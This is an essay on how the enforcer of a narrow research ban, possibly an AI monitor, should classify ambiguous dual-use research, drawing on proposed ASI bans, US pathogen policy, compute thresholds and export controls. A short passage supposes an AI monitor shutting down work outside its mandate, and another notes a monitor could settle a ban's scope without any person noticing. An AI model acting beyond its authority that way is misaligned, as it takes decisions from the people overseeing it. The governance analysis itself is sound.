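# How the enforcer of a narrow research ban should classify ambiguous dual-use research

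## What a research ban asks its enforcer to decide

A research ban legally prohibits a defined kind of research, or paying for it. The United States has one for certain experiments on dangerous pathogens, and since 2025 campaigners and legislators have proposed others for work that leads towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The *enforcer* of a ban is the body or system that decides whether it covers a particular project. The enforcer may be a government agency, a review committee, or an AI monitor that reads research plans and code. It usually has a *narrow mandate*, which means it may stop only one defined kind of activity. An agency that polices ASI research, for example, cannot stop a project for being wasteful or for posing an unrelated danger.

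Suppose a hospital research group trains AI models to read chest scans. To cut training costs, the group develops and publishes a method that reaches the same accuracy with half the computation. The method doesn't depend on chest scans, so a company that builds general-purpose models could try it on its own systems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a ban on ASI research. It is a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the article on research permits narrow applications, including medical diagnosis. It also restricts methods for training general-purpose systems that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources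 required to develop such systems". The hospital's method fits both descriptions. A reviewer who judges it by purpose will clear it, while one who judges it by effect may well stop it, and each can cite the article's wording.

Two other draft laws each favor an answer without settling the question. In the United Kingdom, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, would not let people accused of intentionally facilitating ASI defend themselves by showing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The hospital group's medical purpose would therefore be no defense, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent or recklessness. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit AI systems that have superhuman capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. A training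 method is not a system, so the group looks safe, going by the sponsors' summary, at least until somebody uses the method to build such a system.

A project's *classification* is the decision that it is outside the ban, needs review, or is banned. Classification is hard mainly for *dual-use research*, whose results can serve both permitted and harmful or prohibited ends. This definition is deliberately wide because the term has two established senses, both described in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023). In US export rules, a dual-use item has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones. In biosecurity, the usual definition comes from a 2004 US National Research Council report and covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment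 or national security. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also explain that the mere possibility of misuse is a poor criterion, because even a kitchen knife meets it, and suggest looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Even with that refinement, calling a project dual-use does not establish whether it is legal, since much dual-use research is lawful and should stay so.

The troublesome part is smaller. This *gray zone* is the set of projects on which informed people applying the ban's text in good faith would disagree, and its size depends on the field. For AI, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the pessimistic case that civilian and military research are completely inseparable, whereas industrial chemicals differ from weaponized agents and inspectors can monitor how far a country enriches its uranium. That claim is probably too strong for a ban on ASI, which draws its line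 by how capable a system is, whoever uses it. A scan reader differs from a leading general-purpose model in ways an inspector can measure. The argument does apply to methods like the hospital's, because an algorithm contains little evidence of what its inventors wanted it for.

An enforcer can make two kinds of error. It can clear a project that the ban covers (a *miss*) or stop a project that the ban does not cover (a *wrongful ban*).

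### Uncertain facts and uncertain meaning

Two reviewers might disagree about whether the saving from the hospital's method will carry over to large general-purpose models or vanish. This is a factual disagreement about what the work will produce, and it is reasonable to be unsure. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, and that the benefit of several of the most consequential algorithmic innovations depends on the scale of training. Testing the method on a series of larger models should make the reviewers' estimates converge.

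Now suppose both reviewers accept that the method would halve the cost of training general-purpose models, but only one of them calls that a dramatic reduction. Another measurement cannot help them, because they already agree on every measurement. They are unsure what the ban means, and specifically whether it covers a reduction of this size. Only a decision can settle that, whether by a legislature that amends the text, a court that interprets it, or an enforcer that publishes a figure and keeps to it.

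Reviewers can find out whether they disagree about the facts or about what the ban means by assuming the same result and classifying the project again. If they now agree, the dispute was factual, and they need a test or a better forecast. If they still disagree, they should send the question to whoever has authority to interpret the ban, because another expert report would not settle it.

Legal texts often mix questions of fact with questions of judgment. Under the federal policy on pathogen research that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". That is largely a question of fact. But the policy also requires a decision about what counts as "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system,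 and no virologist can determine in the laboratory how much impairment is enough. ControlAI's draft has a similar problem with "material" improvements in an AI system's dangerous skills. For the purpose of prescribing precautions, it treats an improvement as material if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase". Such a person can measure the increase, but two experts may disagree about whether it is meaningful without either having made a mistake. The draft lets ministers set thresholds, but these count only as evidence and are expressly not conclusive.

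Factual uncertainty is harder to resolve in research because the enforcer has to decide early. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts AI prohibitions by target. Prohibiting what a system can do implies evaluation in advance, prohibiting a particular use implies policing conduct, and prohibiting a harmful result implies incident reports and liability afterwards. A research ban usually applies earlier than any of these, when the enforcer may have only a plan to evaluate and no system. The experiment that would settle the question may also be forbidden. Nobody can show that the hospital's method works on a large general-purpose model without using it to train one, so the enforcer has to rely on forecasts.

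The distinction also affects how anyone can judge the enforcer's record. Later events may reveal a miss if the facts were uncertain, but if the ban's meaning was uncertain, no one can count misses or wrongful bans until someone settles that meaning. A low error rate that an enforcer reports for ambiguous cases may show little more than that its decisions agree with its own reading of the text.

### Where the experience comes from

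Export controls are the first place to look for experience with this kind of sorting. They require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or, in some cases, to share them with foreign nationals at home. The main US rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations. Officials and university compliance offices have used them for decades to classify borderline items against written criteria, so they are the richest source of worked examples on scope and exemptions. But export controls mostly govern who may receive an item. A laboratory that gets an unfavourable classification can apply for a licence or keep the work within the country, whereas under a ban the same classification ends the project.

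Biosecurity review is a closer comparison, because reviewers there judge the experiment itself. Grinbaum and Adomaitis trace the current phase of the debate to 2005, when scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Late in revision, the scientists added a statement that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Some years later, other teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, and they also justified the work as preparation against a pandemic. Critics doubted this justification, and a freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017. The public-health purpose did not remove the risk in either case. The 2005 episode also suggests that enforcers should not rely heavily on declared purposes, which an author can add in one sentence. The US has tried in successive policies to give more weight to likely outcomes,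 most recently in the July 2026 policy on *dangerous gain-of-function research* (DGOF), its name for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways.

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on research towards ASI, so the existing proposals offer drafts and arguments but no past cases. They cover research as well as computer chips because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had arrived at around half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. The draft treaty would require owners to move chips into monitored facilities only when a cluster exceeds the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Much algorithmic research could therefore continue on clusters too small for the hardware controls to cover, and the enforcer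 would have to understand the research itself to catch it.

Scher examines how governments could verify compliance with a treaty but leaves open which research it should prohibit. One of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue is AI review of a laboratory's code, and his example of what such a tool might report is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". He offers this only as an illustration, but if it were used as a definition, the hospital's method would be restricted regardless of its effect on general-purpose models. An AI monitor could therefore decide what the ban covers without any person noticing that the question had come up.

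### What is in force in December 2026

The US policy on pathogen research is in force, but it prohibits only federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, presented it in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit government-wide prohibition on such research. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by US entities, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight and warned that not doing so may count against them if they seek federal funds later. The prohibition mostly excludes purely computational work, including the design of novel biological agents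 in software. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and an earlier suspension of federally funded work that might qualify as DGOF continues until the guidance and the new review bodies are in place. The policy does not change export controls, which remain in force.

The three ASI texts are proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the US bill on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. He wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That week, President Trump repeated his opposition to what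 he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The British bill has no better prospects. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September as a private member's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

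### Three demands that conflict

People who support a ban want its enforcer to miss few violations, because even one could do severe harm. Scher and colleagues argue that a single successful ASI project could cause human extinction. An uncontrolled outbreak from a laboratory would be less severe but still serious.

Supporters of a ban should also want its enforcer to wrongly prohibit as little research as possible, and many do. Roll Call noted that Casar, while presenting his bill, spoke excitedly about the "medical breakthroughs" AI might bring, which is roughly what the hospital group has in mind. In biology, infectious disease experts have already warned, in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that the new restrictions could weaken preparedness for future outbreaks. If they are right, overreach by a biosecurity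 enforcer would add to the danger the policy is meant to reduce. Given the ban's text and the available evidence, an enforcer can usually prohibit less research wrongly only by permitting more research wrongly, and vice versa.

Finally, the enforcer should be faithful to its mandate, deciding by the ban's own test and not by its private view of what would be best. This is easy to confuse with accuracy, but it can lead to worse results, either by leaving dangerous work alone or by stopping harmless work. An AI monitor with authority over ASI research might find a reckless pathogen experiment in a laboratory's files. Shutting it down could do great good and would still be outside the monitor's authority. The draft treaty also restricts methods for training AI across scattered computers, on the ground that they would undermine verification. An enforcer would have to stop such a project even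 if it were convinced that the project was harmless. The temptation to depart from the ban's test is strongest in ambiguous cases, where an official who fears missing a violation can always read "dramatically" a little more broadly and still feel faithful to the text.

An enforcer meets these demands through a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Turn the ban's wording into a test that reviewers can apply.
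2. Settle whether the project is within the ban's scope, and whether an exemption applies.
3. Judge what the work is likely to produce.
4. Clear the project, send it for review or ban it, given the remaining doubt and the cost of each kind of error.
5. Hear appeals, and open past decisions to audit, including decisions to clear.
6. Check that the decisions taken together still fall within the original mandate.

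## Turning the ban into a test: lists, thresholds, purposes and effects

A legislature can define what a research ban covers in five ways. It can list objects, such as named chemicals or training techniques. It can set a numerical threshold, such as a maximum amount of computation. It can forbid a stage of work, such as testing a device, while still allowing scientists to study the device on paper. It can also base the ban on the researcher's purpose, or on the work's expected effect regardless of what the researcher intends.

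The choice of criterion affects which projects are stopped. The hospital group's training method is new, so no list of forbidden techniques would include it. The group trains small models, which keeps it under any plausible computing limit and well short of the stage of training a large general-purpose system. Its purpose is medical. Only a reviewer who looks at the expected effect on general-purpose models has a reason to stop the project. If dangerous methods often start out this way, reviewers using the other four criteria will miss them. But a test of effects will burden many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones if such methods rarely carry over to larger systems.

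An enforcer can compare the criteria by asking whether reviewers can observe the relevant fact before the work starts, how easily researchers can game each criterion, what it wrongly includes or omits, and how fast it goes out of date.

| Criterion | Observable beforehand? | How researchers can game it | What it wrongly includes or omits | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of objects | Yes, if the plan names its materials or methods | Alter the object slightly | Includes harmless uses of a listed item; omits anything new | Quickly, with each invention |
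| Numerical threshold | Yes, if researchers must plan the quantity | Stay just below it, or split the work | Includes harmless large projects; omits dangerous efficient ones | Quickly, where efficiency improves |
| Stage of work | Usually, because the forbidden step needs preparation | Stop one step short, or simulate the step | Includes harmless tests; omits dangerous groundwork | Slowly, until the permitted stages are enough |
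| Purpose | Only through declarations and indirect evidence | Declare a different purpose | Includes hopeless attempts; omits dangerous by-products | Hardly at all |
| Expected effect | Only as a forecast | Understate the likely result | Little in principle; in practice, whatever the forecast gets wrong | Hardly at all, though forecasts do |

No type of test in the table does well on every criterion. Lists and numerical thresholds are easy to check in advance but quickly go out of date. Tests based on purpose or effect stay useful for longer, but reviewers must infer someone's intentions or predict a result to apply them.

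### When it pays to decide in advance

Lists and numbers are *rules*, which fix the ban's content in advance. Purpose and expected effect usually work as *standards*, which leave the content to judgment in each case. In the standard economic comparison of the two, *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to settle the details before any case arises, while standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who judges them afterwards.

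Whether a detailed rule or a vaguer standard is cheaper depends on the number of similar cases, because the legislature pays to write a rule once and everyone who applies it saves a little each time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert panel spends $2 million writing a detailed rule on training methods, after which it costs $1,000 to classify each project. A vaguer standard costs $200,000 to draft, but each project then needs $10,000 of expert time. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start and saves $9,000 per project, so it is cheaper if there are more than 200 projects.

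A rule saves effort only when the cases are alike, and a rule about training runs doesn't help when the next project concerns a new kind of computer memory. Large training runs resemble one another in the respects that matter and will come up often, so they suit a rule. Gray-zone projects tend to be odd in their own ways, and writing a detailed rule for each in advance would be wasteful. The count of cases should also include projects that never reach the enforcer, because researchers and their lawyers have to interpret the ban whenever they plan something near its edge. Kaplow pointed out that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

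Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from when officials supply the detail. A single computing limit for all AI is a crude rule, but a schedule with different limits for language models, medical imaging and weather forecasting is also a rule, though a more elaborate and expensive one. Critics often object that rules cover the wrong cases, but much of that complaint is about crude rules, so it is a weaker argument for standards than it seems.

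In Kaplow's model, officials decide what a standard requires after people have acted, when they can usually see what happened. An enforcer that wants to prevent dangerous research must decide beforehand, so it pays for expert judgment without the benefit of hindsight. Rules also go out of date, and if training methods change so much that the panel has to start again every year, a rule justifies its cost only if it covers more than 200 similar projects a year.

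AI reviewers could strengthen the case for standards over rules. If an AI monitor cut the cost of applying the standard from $10,000 to $1,500 per project, the rule would need 3,600 projects to break even. But cheaper review for the enforcer does not help researchers who cannot predict the outcome. Giving them access to the monitor would help, although they could then reword a plan until it passed.

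### The chemical weapons model: purpose, types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses lists and a purpose test for different jobs. Its lists, called schedules, name toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them. The schedules identify chemicals for verification measures, such as declarations and inspections, and the treaty states explicitly that they do not define chemical weapons (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 2019).

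The definition is much wider. It covers every toxic chemical or precursor except those intended for permitted purposes, provided that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes" (copy kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre). Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not it appears in a schedule.

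Chlorine is the usual example. Water companies and factories use it in bulk, so banning the substance would be absurd. But it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it as a method of warfare, an act of terrorism or any other deliberate attempt to harm, according to *What is a chemical weapon?* on the disarmament website The Trench. The website adds that the criterion also lets the treaty cover chemicals that nobody has developed yet. This matters because the schedules lag behind developments in chemistry. Novichok nerve agents were already illegal as weapons when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the treaty's members did not add them to the schedules until the following year.

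A standard also governs additions to the schedules. According to National Authority CWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, when members decide whether to add a toxic chemical to Schedule 2, they consider whether it poses "a significant risk to the object and purpose" of the treaty because of its toxicity and other properties that would make it suitable as a weapon. Members make that judgment once for each chemical, and afterwards inspectors only have to check the list.

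The words about types and quantities make the purpose test workable because an inspector can check a stated purpose against physical evidence, without having to know what anyone privately intends. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks might reasonably hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. A factory that says it makes pesticide has the wrong type of chemical if it stocks a precursor that no pesticide requires.

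An enforcer of an AI research ban could apply the same test to training projects, treating the data and kind of model as the type and the computation as the quantity. A hospital project that trains a model on chest scans with a few dozen chips fits its stated medical purpose. If the same group tried its method on a trillion words of general text, that purpose would no longer explain the experiment, and a reviewer could say so without accusing anyone of lying.

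The comparison does not hold for published methods. An algorithm can be copied any number of times after one small experiment, so there may be no suspicious quantity to find, as there could be with a stockpile. The hospital group is also honest about its purpose, and its work fits that purpose. The possible danger comes from what other people could do with the result. A purpose test will not stop a dangerous by-product of innocent work, even if an inspector can check the purpose reliably.

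Purpose tests are more useful against organizations that pursue the prohibited goal as their main business. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly state the aim of building systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban would quickly end such announcements, but a company pursuing that aim would still have to recruit staff, brief them and allocate money, all of which leaves evidence. Courts already infer intent from this kind of evidence in theft and murder trials. Purpose tests would probably help a good deal to prevent open ASI projects, but they would help little in classifying ambiguous research.

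### Stopping at a stage, or judging the effect

Nuclear test bans restrict one stage of weapons development, the test itself. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. Weapons designers could still do calculations and drawings. A test is a distinct event that other countries can often detect, so enforcers don't have to judge a researcher's intentions. Scher and colleagues think the 1974 treaty at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads.

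The later Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons draws the line at an even later stage. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but Scher and colleagues observe that it does not try to keep anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They consider this too weak for ASI. An illegal nuclear test does not by itself destroy a city, but by the end of the forbidden stage of an ASI project, the dangerous system would already exist. Their draft therefore also covers "precursor steps". This makes the stage criterion much less simple, since somebody must decide which earlier steps count.

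The draft's first article sets a standard based on effect, barring parties from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce ASI. US biosecurity policy is also based on effect, and lists seven effects that an experiment might have on a biological agent. Of the five criteria, effect comes closest to what supporters of a ban care about. It would cover the hospital's method if, and only if, the method made general-purpose systems much cheaper.

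The people who know most about the likely effect of the research are the ones who want to do it. A group that expects a large gain can describe its plan as routine engineering, and one that is unsure can choose the lower estimate. An enforcer can reduce this problem by judging what competent outsiders would expect from the plan, but it has to pay those outsiders, and they will know less about the work than the applicants do.

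### Compute thresholds

The best-developed rules for AI are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Computation is a proxy for what the finished system can do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability itself, but no one can confidently predict that before training the system. Computation is easier to know in advance. Recital 112 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that training general-purpose models involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer usually knows that it will cross a limit well before it does.

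The AI Act uses a computing threshold as a *rebuttable presumption*, which settles the matter unless somebody shows otherwise. The Act classifies some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer but not a ban. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That figure is unchanged in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

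The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using broader criteria in an annex to the Act. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months at the earliest, and only for new reasons that have arisen since.

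MIRI's draft treaty sets lower thresholds with heavier consequences. Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no approval or monitoring. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Above 10^24, the draft bans training unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 for *post-training* (further training of an existing model), aimed largely at the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available for download, so a treaty could not stop people from using them but might stop large modifications.

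Scher and colleagues chose the lower threshold partly for practical reasons. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a secret project using a permitted cluster would be slow to reach the upper one. The upper threshold was slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves a buffer for better algorithms.

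Developers can stay just under any such threshold, as chip makers have done with export limits. Both texts guard against some of the simpler tricks. The AI Act counts cumulative computation, so splitting a run in two doesn't lower the total. The draft treaty counts operations either as half-precision equivalents or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

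Neither approach keeps the number current. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to brief governments that September on updating it, and that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The draft treaty would allow faster changes, because the head of its technical body could alter a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

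Whether an outdated threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as ordinary developers get more computing power, but one meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, because the same computation then produces a more capable system. A research ban has the second aim, so its enforcer should be wary of European arguments for raising the limit.

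### A run that fits the number and defeats its purpose

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5×10^23 FLOP under the draft treaty. That is half the prohibited amount, so the run falls in the monitored band. But the company has a training method three times as efficient as the one in use when negotiators chose the thresholds. To get an equally capable model with the old method, it would have needed:

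3 × (5×10^23) = 1.5×10^24 FLOP

This is 50 percent above the ban's threshold. But the law counts the operations the chips perform, so the run stays in the monitored band. A threefold gain is plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, and that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone brought a 7.2-fold reduction. At the historical rate, it would take a little over four years for a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, to match what once took 10^24.

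The draft has a second test for the company's run. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. If the new method isn't on it, inspectors must refuse the run even though the computation is within bounds. A list of permitted techniques avoids the usual weakness of a list of banned ones, because a new technique starts out forbidden and developers gain nothing by slightly altering an old one. But it also delays harmless inventions until somebody approves them. And it does not help if the run is below 10^22 FLOP or the technical body has already approved the method, perhaps because a hospital needed it.

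The enforcer could instead multiply the operations by the method's efficiency relative to the old one and compare the result with the threshold. This seems simpler, but it requires a forecast of how efficient the method will be in the run under review, which a computing threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. In this example, the company would exceed the threshold if its method were more than twice as efficient as the old one. The hospital's method, which halves the computation, would put the same run exactly at the threshold if its advantage carried over in full. But it might not, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about how much of it would. A method that is three times as efficient on small models might be only one and a half times as efficient here, which would make the equivalent figure 7.5×10^23 and the run legal.

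### Combining a cheap rule with a standard

An enforcer can screen all projects with a cheap rule and have experts judge only those it flags. Suppose 1,000 projects arise in a year, with the same invented costs as earlier. Judging every project by a standard would cost $10 million. Screening them all by a rule would cost $1 million, and fully reviewing the 50 it flags would cost another $500,000.

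Almost all of that saving comes from the 950 projects that nobody examines closely. If the screen is a computing threshold, the hospital's project will be among them. The enforcer can add a second trigger, such as whether a project develops a new training method that could work outside its original field. Reviewers can answer that from a research plan without predicting the size of the effect. If the trigger selects another 200 projects, review costs rise by $2 million, which is still far less than the cost of judging every project. For a ban whose supporters fear even one miss, the extra review looks worth the money, provided that the trigger only sends projects to review and does not prohibit them.

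The three legal texts combine rules and standards differently, and each leaves researchers with a different uncertainty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company cannot assume that an unscheduled chemical is permitted, because the general purpose criterion always applies. Under the AI Act, a developer above the threshold may win an exception and one below it may be designated, so neither can rely completely on the number. MIRI's draft gives firmer assurance for the smallest training runs, which need no approval, although its separate restrictions on research still apply. It treats any unauthorized development that breaks its training limits as aimed at creating ASI. This removes the need to prove motive, but a medical laboratory that broke the limits through carelessness could be classified as a superintelligence project.

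Every power to depart from the rule corrects some errors but makes the rule less useful for planning. A legislature can preserve some of that predictability by allowing departures in one direction only. If it worries most about failing to catch dangerous projects, it can let the enforcer call in projects below the threshold and refuse exceptions above it. Researchers above the threshold then know the ban applies to them, while those below it bear the uncertainty. If it worries more about wrongful bans, it can allow exceptions above the threshold and promise that nobody below it will face review, which would leave the hospital group free to publish.

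The enforcer can also restore some predictability as it gains experience. Reviewers will need to judge the first few efficiency methods from medical imaging individually, at $10,000 each in the example. After a few dozen, they should know which features led them to clear some and stop others. Because similar projects will keep arriving, it is then worth publishing those features as a rule, with a date for revising it.

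## Settling scope and exemptions first: how export controls are applied to research

An enforcer can settle many cases without predicting what the research will produce, by first checking whether the ban applies to the project and whether an exemption covers it. US export controls have the most developed procedure for this. If an American university shows controlled technology to a foreign student, even on its own campus, the law treats that as an export to the student's home country, known as a *deemed export*. The hospital group would therefore have to consider export rules as soon as a doctoral student from abroad joined the project.

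### The order of review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 732* lays out numbered steps for applying them, which come down to five questions:

1. Does another agency have exclusive jurisdiction over the item?
2. Is the technology or software publicly available, which usually puts it outside the regulations?
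3. Does an entry on the Commerce Control List describe the item?
4. If the entry covers things "specially designed" for some product, does the item meet that definition?
5. Whatever the list says, does the expected use or user require a licence?

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination, since most entries require one for some countries and not others. A research ban has no equivalent step. Exporters normally answer these questions themselves, though they can ask BIS for an official classification. An exporter who gets an answer wrong still needs any licence the rules require.

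Jurisdiction comes first because it decides whose rules apply. The State Department controls military items through the US Munitions List. If that list describes an item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the reviewer does not need to consult the Commerce list, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review*. The reviewer can settle jurisdiction without judging how dangerous the item is. The same approach would help an AI monitor for superintelligence research, because the monitor could leave a reckless pathogen experiment to the responsible agency without assessing it.

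The Commerce list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion, each with separate groups for equipment, materials, software and technology. Reviewers check entries for formerly military items before the others, and specific descriptions before catch-all paragraphs. An item that fits no entry receives the label EAR99 and can usually go to most destinations without a licence. BIS also has temporary codes for items it wants to control while it decides whether they need their own entry. These codes partly make up for the slowness of lists, because the agency can act on a new invention before settling its permanent status.

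### "Specially designed": what the definition catches and releases

Many entries cover a named product and any parts "specially designed" for it. In ordinary English, that phrase depends on what the designer intended, which is hard to prove. BIS's *Part 772* defines it by a two-stage test instead, informally called "catch" and "release".

The definition covers an item if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or functions in the control entry. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a specifically listed product. This second test is very broad, so six provisions release some items. Screws, washers and similar hardware are released whatever their shape. So is a part equivalent to one used in an uncontrolled product that is already in production. Other provisions release items the developer knew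 would serve both controlled and uncontrolled products, and items developed for general use with no particular product in mind.

BIS illustrates the catch with a garage door opener. One entry controls devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another machine act, so somebody could connect one to a detonator. But it is not specially designed for setting off explosives, because its range is short and its encoding is simpler than such devices usually require. A transmitter with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

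A reviewer could examine the hospital's method in much the same way. If the method saves computation by skipping the blank margins of an X-ray, it has no property peculiarly responsible for reducing the computation that general-purpose training needs. If it changes how any neural network learns from its errors, it may well have such a property. This test replaces the vague question of whether the method is "dual-use" with one that an engineer can investigate, though it doesn't establish how much computation the method would save on a big model.

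Three of the six releases depend on what the developer knew or intended. These are available only if the claim is supported by documents from the time of development, such as early design notes, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. This is a sensible guard against convenient declarations. The late public-health statement in the 1918 influenza paper would not satisfy such a rule by itself, but a grant application written before the experiments might.

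A ban on superintelligence research could borrow this structure, but not the release for general-purpose items. Export officials release such items because a bolt with many uses, for example, reveals little about missiles. An enforcer worried about general-purpose AI would be most concerned about training methods that work on every kind of task, and the same release would clear those methods.

### Catch-all clauses on use and user

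A *catch-all clause* can require a licence for an item that no entry describes, because of its expected use or user. The regulations specify circumstances in which an exporter may not knowingly send even an EAR99 item to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons project, and separate rules cover certain military users and named companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately avoiding questions doesn't protect an exporter.

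Catch-all clauses let officials control a harmless-looking item without classifying the item itself as dangerous. In a research ban, such a clause could stop the hospital group from helping a company apply the group's method to a secret superintelligence project, while still allowing the medical work. The enforcer would need evidence about the company but would not have to forecast how well the method scales.

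This works only if there is a recipient to investigate. When the group publishes its method, it makes the method available to everyone and may know nothing about who will use it. Export controls mostly don't cover that case because they exclude published information.

### The fundamental research exclusion

The exemption for open science grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when Reagan administration officials feared that Soviet scientists were acquiring militarily useful technology from American universities and conferences. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that universities accounted for little of the damaging leakage compared with other channels. The panel argued that the country would gain more from fast, open research than from secrecy.

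President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued on 21 September 1985. The directive defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities, colleges or laboratories, the government should classify it as secret. The directive still allows restrictions set by statute, so the export regulations need their own version of the exemption.

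Under the *fundamental research exclusion*, technology or software that arises from fundamental research is outside the Export Administration Regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. The State Department has a narrower exclusion for military technical data, limited mainly to research at accredited US institutions of higher learning.

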